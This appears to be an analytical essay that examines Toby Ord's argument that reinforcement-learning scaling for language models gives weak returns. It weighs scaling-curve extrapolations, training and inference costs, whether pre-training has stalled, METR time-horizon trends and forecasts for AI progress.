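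That is likely, but Jacob's distinction applies here too. A method that gets the same results with a tenth of the compute moves the curve to the left, which gives the company a single tenfold gain. The next tenfold increase in compute improves results no more than it did before. To change Ord's conclusion about slopes, a new method has to raise the exponent or the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' better loss function, for instance, raised the exponent only from 1.77 to 2.01 when the rest of the ScaleRL recipe was already in place. Doubling the slope took a whole new recipe, and companies would have to keep finding improvements of that size to keep making the curve steeper.

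### Extending the line by six tenfold steps

Ord's million-fold figure assumes that performance keeps improving at the same rate through six more tenfold increases in RL compute. That can't happen on AIME, where o3 already scores 88%. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, it would reach 100% after about 6 times more RL compute. Ord describes the straight line on the o1 chart as presumably the middle of an S-curve, so the million-fold figure must refer to some broader measure of ability, for which nobody has a curve.

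Even over much shorter extrapolations, a good fit is a poor guide to later performance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

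They also proved, for a simplified model of RL, that both curves are good approximations over a short range. This makes OpenAI's straight line less reassuring, since almost any smooth S-curve is fairly straight in the middle. The ScaleRL extrapolations were more successful, but they too went only about 2 to 3 times beyond the compute used for fitting, which is fewer than two doublings, while a million-fold increase is about 20.

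Meta's curves for Muse Spark add a second company's results to the public evidence. Meta reports that success on the training tasks rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16 attempts. But a step takes more compute when attempts are longer. If the length of attempts grew in proportion to the number of steps, the line would have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Meta's results therefore can't confirm or refute Ord's slope.

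The longest successful extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents from scratch on two games and predicted how agents would perform with up to 100 times more compute. The predictions failed for average scores but worked for Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The researchers calculated these ratings by comparing two agents' scores on the same levels and counting the higher as a win. Ratings rose by roughly 220 to 240 points per tenfold increase in compute, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent wins nearly 80% of the time.

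This is mildly encouraging for Ord's approach, because a rating has no maximum, so a straight line can continue for longer. But the evidence covers only two of the six steps, and it comes from agents very unlike language models. Zheng and colleagues also found that the overall trend hid irregularities in one of the games, and they argue against expecting scaling laws for every RL task.

The slope of RL also appears to depend on the model it starts from. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human chess games, then used RL to train them on chess puzzles. The more games a model was pre-trained on, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on maths. Tan, Geng and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to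 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more efficiently from RL, though the advantage of size tapered off.

If better pre-training makes the gains from RL steeper, a slope measured on o1 is too pessimistic for a company that is also improving its base model. Under the law Shen and colleagues fitted, the best share of training compute to give RL grows with the budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range they simulated. Ord's 3:1 split between pre-training and RL gives RL 25%, which is close considering how different the methods are. But a company can only benefit from the steeper slope by improving its pre-training, and Ord thinks progress there has already stalled.

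## What weaker returns would mean for costs and timelines

### Why cheap RL growth ends

RL's poor returns hardly mattered at first, because companies spent so little on it. Count pre-training as 1 unit of compute and RL as *r* units. Ten times more RL then multiplies the total by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

| RL relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after 10 times more RL | Training bill multiplied by |
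|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have looked like the first row, with OpenAI using about 9% more training compute to get a gain that would otherwise have taken three times as many tokens on every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a company has to multiply its training bill by 5.5 to get the same gain.

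In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a bar chart in which RL compute had grown to about the size of pre-training compute. Ord took this as a sign that xAI had reached the third row, and guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind. The chart has no numbers, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay thought it showed little more than that xAI had used more RL than last time. But Ord's argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. If RL compute was really only a third of pre-training compute, the next tenfold increase in RL would still multiply the total training cost by 3.25, and xAI would reach equality by tripling its RL compute.

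By Ord's estimate, companies had increased RL compute about a million-fold by late 2025 while at most doubling their training costs. They can't repeat an increase that large for so little money. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data centre. Ord calculates that to give it a GPT-level jump through RL alone, xAI would have to replace every chip with five data centres of that size and then use five years of the world's electricity. Jones's board-game results imply a smaller increase of about 50,000-fold, but that would still require 50,000 data centres and about three months of the world's electricity. So Ord's conclusion that companies can't repeat the increase holds even if his million-fold figure for a GPT-level jump is about 20 times too high.

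Ord's revised estimate left room for one or two more cheap tenfold increases in RL. In his thread with Tremlett, he explained that RL could grow about 10 times before it matches pre-training, and then 10 times again because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a training run 10 times larger than before. In the table, those two steps take the total from 1.1 to 11. The second is affordable, but not as cheap as the early ones were. Ord thinks a GPT-level jump requires six tenfold steps, and these would be two of them.

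Firm figures for RL's share of training compute in 2026 are hard to find. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) said that few groups can still afford to do complete post-training (the stages after pre-training, including RL) at the frontier, and compared the situation to pre-training in early 2023. One would expect this if the cheap phase were ending, though it is a general impression rather than a measurement.

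### Has pre-training stalled?

The high cost of RL slows progress only if companies have no better way to spend the money. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if pre-training still scales well, companies can spend on both, and poor returns from RL would leave them no worse off than when they had only pre-training. Ord's forecast therefore also depends on his second premise, that pre-training has stalled.

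Ord's main evidence is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. He cites leaks that OpenAI was disappointed with the model, and how little the company promoted it before shelving it. GPT-4 had amazed people and forced researchers to write new benchmarks, while GPT-4.5, in Ord's view, climbed about half of one benchmark.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that GPT-4.5 had only 10 to 15 times as much training compute as GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, that is 50% to 60% of the jump between full GPT generations, so people should have expected about half the excitement. One commenter said GPT-4.5 also scored 10 times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, the set of real software problems.

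Ord also asked why OpenAI never turned its largest model into a reasoning model. One possible answer is that it needed too much memory. A commenter had estimated that a model like GPT-4.5 might have 7 trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training), which would take up about 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best widely available servers of the time held about 1.5 terabytes, so one copy of the model would have needed five of them, and long chains of thought would have been slow and expensive. Nvidia's newer racks hold nearly 14 terabytes. Ord responded that if large models are too slow or costly to use, this is itself a serious drawback of scaling them up. That is fair, but this problem, unlike a shortage of good text, can be fixed with better hardware.

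Ord worries most about text. He doubts that smaller errors in predicting the next token still make a model more useful, though he doesn't dispute the scaling laws, which describe how those errors shrink as compute grows. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes. GPT-4 had already learned from most of the best writing available, so he expects little from adding more forum comments.

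The evidence since then is mixed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, counted several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and large increases in RL, but saw no very large jump from any of them. But Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning in a single forward pass, without writing anything out, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. Better or larger base models are the most likely explanation.

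Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (December 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Ord's preprint puts pre-training for the o3 generation at around 10²⁵, so most of these models used less than 10 times as much, or under half a GPT-level jump. The figure doesn't separate pre-training from RL, and "most" may leave out the largest models. Still, it supports Ord's view that growth in training compute had slowed. It also shows that a company can make a great deal of progress without much of that growth, which weakens the inference from slow scaling to slow progress.

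By February 2026, Ord himself expected companies to go back to pre-training and get what they could from more of it. His phrase in the thread, "running out of steam", fits the evidence better than "stalled".

### What customers would pay

On LessWrong, Ord estimated what longer reasoning could cost ordinary users. Many pay $20 a month, a little under $1 a day. If a GPT-level jump takes 1,000 times more inference, the same amount of use would cost nearly $1,000 a day. He thought $10 a day was about the most that companies could charge most people in the near future, since that comes to $3,650 a year, more than they spend on a computer and phone together. He could imagine $30 a day, roughly the cost of owning a car, but only if people also used AI much more. So he saw room for one tenfold increase in the cost of a query. After that, inference per query could grow only as fast as inference got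 cheaper.

The commenter Ord was answering thought prices would rise with the value of the work, because a model that can finish a longer task does more valuable work. The commenter expected the model to still cost less to run than hiring a person. Ord granted that some industrial users, such as software companies, might pay 100 or 1,000 times more per query, but he was sceptical.

OpenAI has made a bolder version of the commenter's argument, with two charts showing that its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled each year. It argued that compute makes better models, which bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. In the thread with Tremlett, Ord doubted that compute was driving revenue so directly. Under the scaling laws, a company has to double its compute about 20 times to halve a model's prediction error, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if such weak returns made revenue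 grow at exactly the same rate as compute. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy.

Epoch AI instead objects that high inference costs don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year.

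Companies achieve these savings by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and buying chips that do more computation per dollar. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, since models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents, however well companies train them. Imitation also works unusually well on benchmarks, so the real savings may be smaller than the measured ones.

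An illustrative calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a new ability takes 1,000 times more inference than customers now pay for, they will accept a price *w* times higher, and costs fall by *g* orders of magnitude a year. The wait is then

log₁₀(1,000/*w*) / *g* years.

| Rate at which costs fall | Wait at today's price | Wait if customers pay 10 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year | 6 years | 4 years |
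| Epoch AI, low end: 5 times a year | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, high end: 10 times a year | 3 years | 2 years |

Ord's rate is for the cost of a token, while Epoch AI's is for the cost of a result, so it includes savings from needing fewer tokens. Epoch AI's rate is the better one to use here because customers buy results. GPT-4 came out just under three years after GPT-3. At Epoch AI's faster rate, longer reasoning alone could deliver an affordable GPT-level jump about as often as pre-training once did. At Ord's rate, each jump would take twice as long.

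### What an AI agent costs per hour

The other half of the disagreement is whether AI stays cheaper than people as it takes on longer tasks. The best data come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and times people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the cost of running a model at its time horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model can do two-hour tasks and each costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. He took the costs from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But hourly costs rose steeply as tasks neared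 the longest a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, and that practical use would therefore fall increasingly behind the reported horizons. He also noted that METR had used o1's price to estimate prices for some of the OpenAI models, and that the true costs could be several times lower.

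A 2026 reply on LessWrong identified a bigger problem. The horizontal axis of METR's chart shows the spending limit per task, and most tasks cost much less than the limit. A model's horizon at a given limit also depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, which need the larger budget. For GPT-5, Ord was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The reply reports that, in METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

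Successful runs near the time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that percentage hadn't risen across successive leading models. The author also calculated an "affordable" horizon, which counts only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Even with the limit at 1/32 of that pay, the affordable horizon doubled about every three months.

The 3% is probably too low, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks and a company pays for failures too. If a failure costs as much as a success, then at a 50% success rate the true figure is 6%. The author also had to estimate prices from token counts. But these errors could hide a rising trend only if they grew from one model to the next, and the trend was still flat when the author included failures. The reply uses more models and newer ones than Ord did, and its argument is stronger on this point. Longer tasks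 do cost more to run, as Ord expected, but people also charge more for them.

### Ord's forecasts and the record so far

In the February 2026 thread, Ord estimated that compute scaling would contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He didn't mean that progress itself would halve. Compute would still matter, but it would no longer be the main factor in how fast AI improved. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, because companies still had some room to scale RL and a lot of new compute was coming, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also allowed that researchers might find a new way to use compute, as they had when they shifted from pre-training to reasoning.

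His forecast for AI as a whole is deliberately much vaguer. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that had doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than 100.

Weak returns to compute are only one of his reasons. AI models keep mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities they would need to become the kind of AI he has in mind. Most work also lacks the checkable answers that RL relies on. An AI that learned to run a café the way models learn maths would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. He also thinks AI may need new ideas of a kind that current models haven't shown they can produce. But he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

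METR's latest results show no slowdown. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), or increasing tenfold per year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Greenblatt's doubling times for the same kind of trend were 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

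Ord wasn't the only one to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. By November 2026 the rate was still about the same.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

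According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best model METR had measured at the start of 2026 managed about five hours. A rise from 5 to 27 hours in roughly a year is about fivefold, half the increase that a 3.6-month doubling time implies. But METR added longer and harder tasks in between, and the gap is within the error that ErnestScribbler found, so the doubling time is the better guide to the pace.

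METR's trend can't show how much of the progress came from RL, because new models also improve in other ways and AI now does part of the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study from the same month, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, gives an interpretation more favorable to Ord's argument. On Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL a year later. If so, much of the fast progress in 2026 came from one more company using up the cheap gains from RL,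 and the slowdown has been postponed. If coding agents caused the speed-up instead, it could last longer, because they could keep speeding up research after RL becomes expensive.

Ord warned in February, before the results came in, that METR's horizons might keep rising even if he was right. He argues that the cost of longer reasoning rises very steeply, and METR measures what a model can do with little regard to cost. The caveat is fair, but the affordable horizons posted on LessWrong test it directly, and they grew about as fast as the unlimited ones. They only cover models up to early 2026, so we don't know whether the 27-hour horizons are equally affordable.

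He also warned that RL's narrow gains would make benchmarks less representative of a model's other abilities. The November results give this some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did, however, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.
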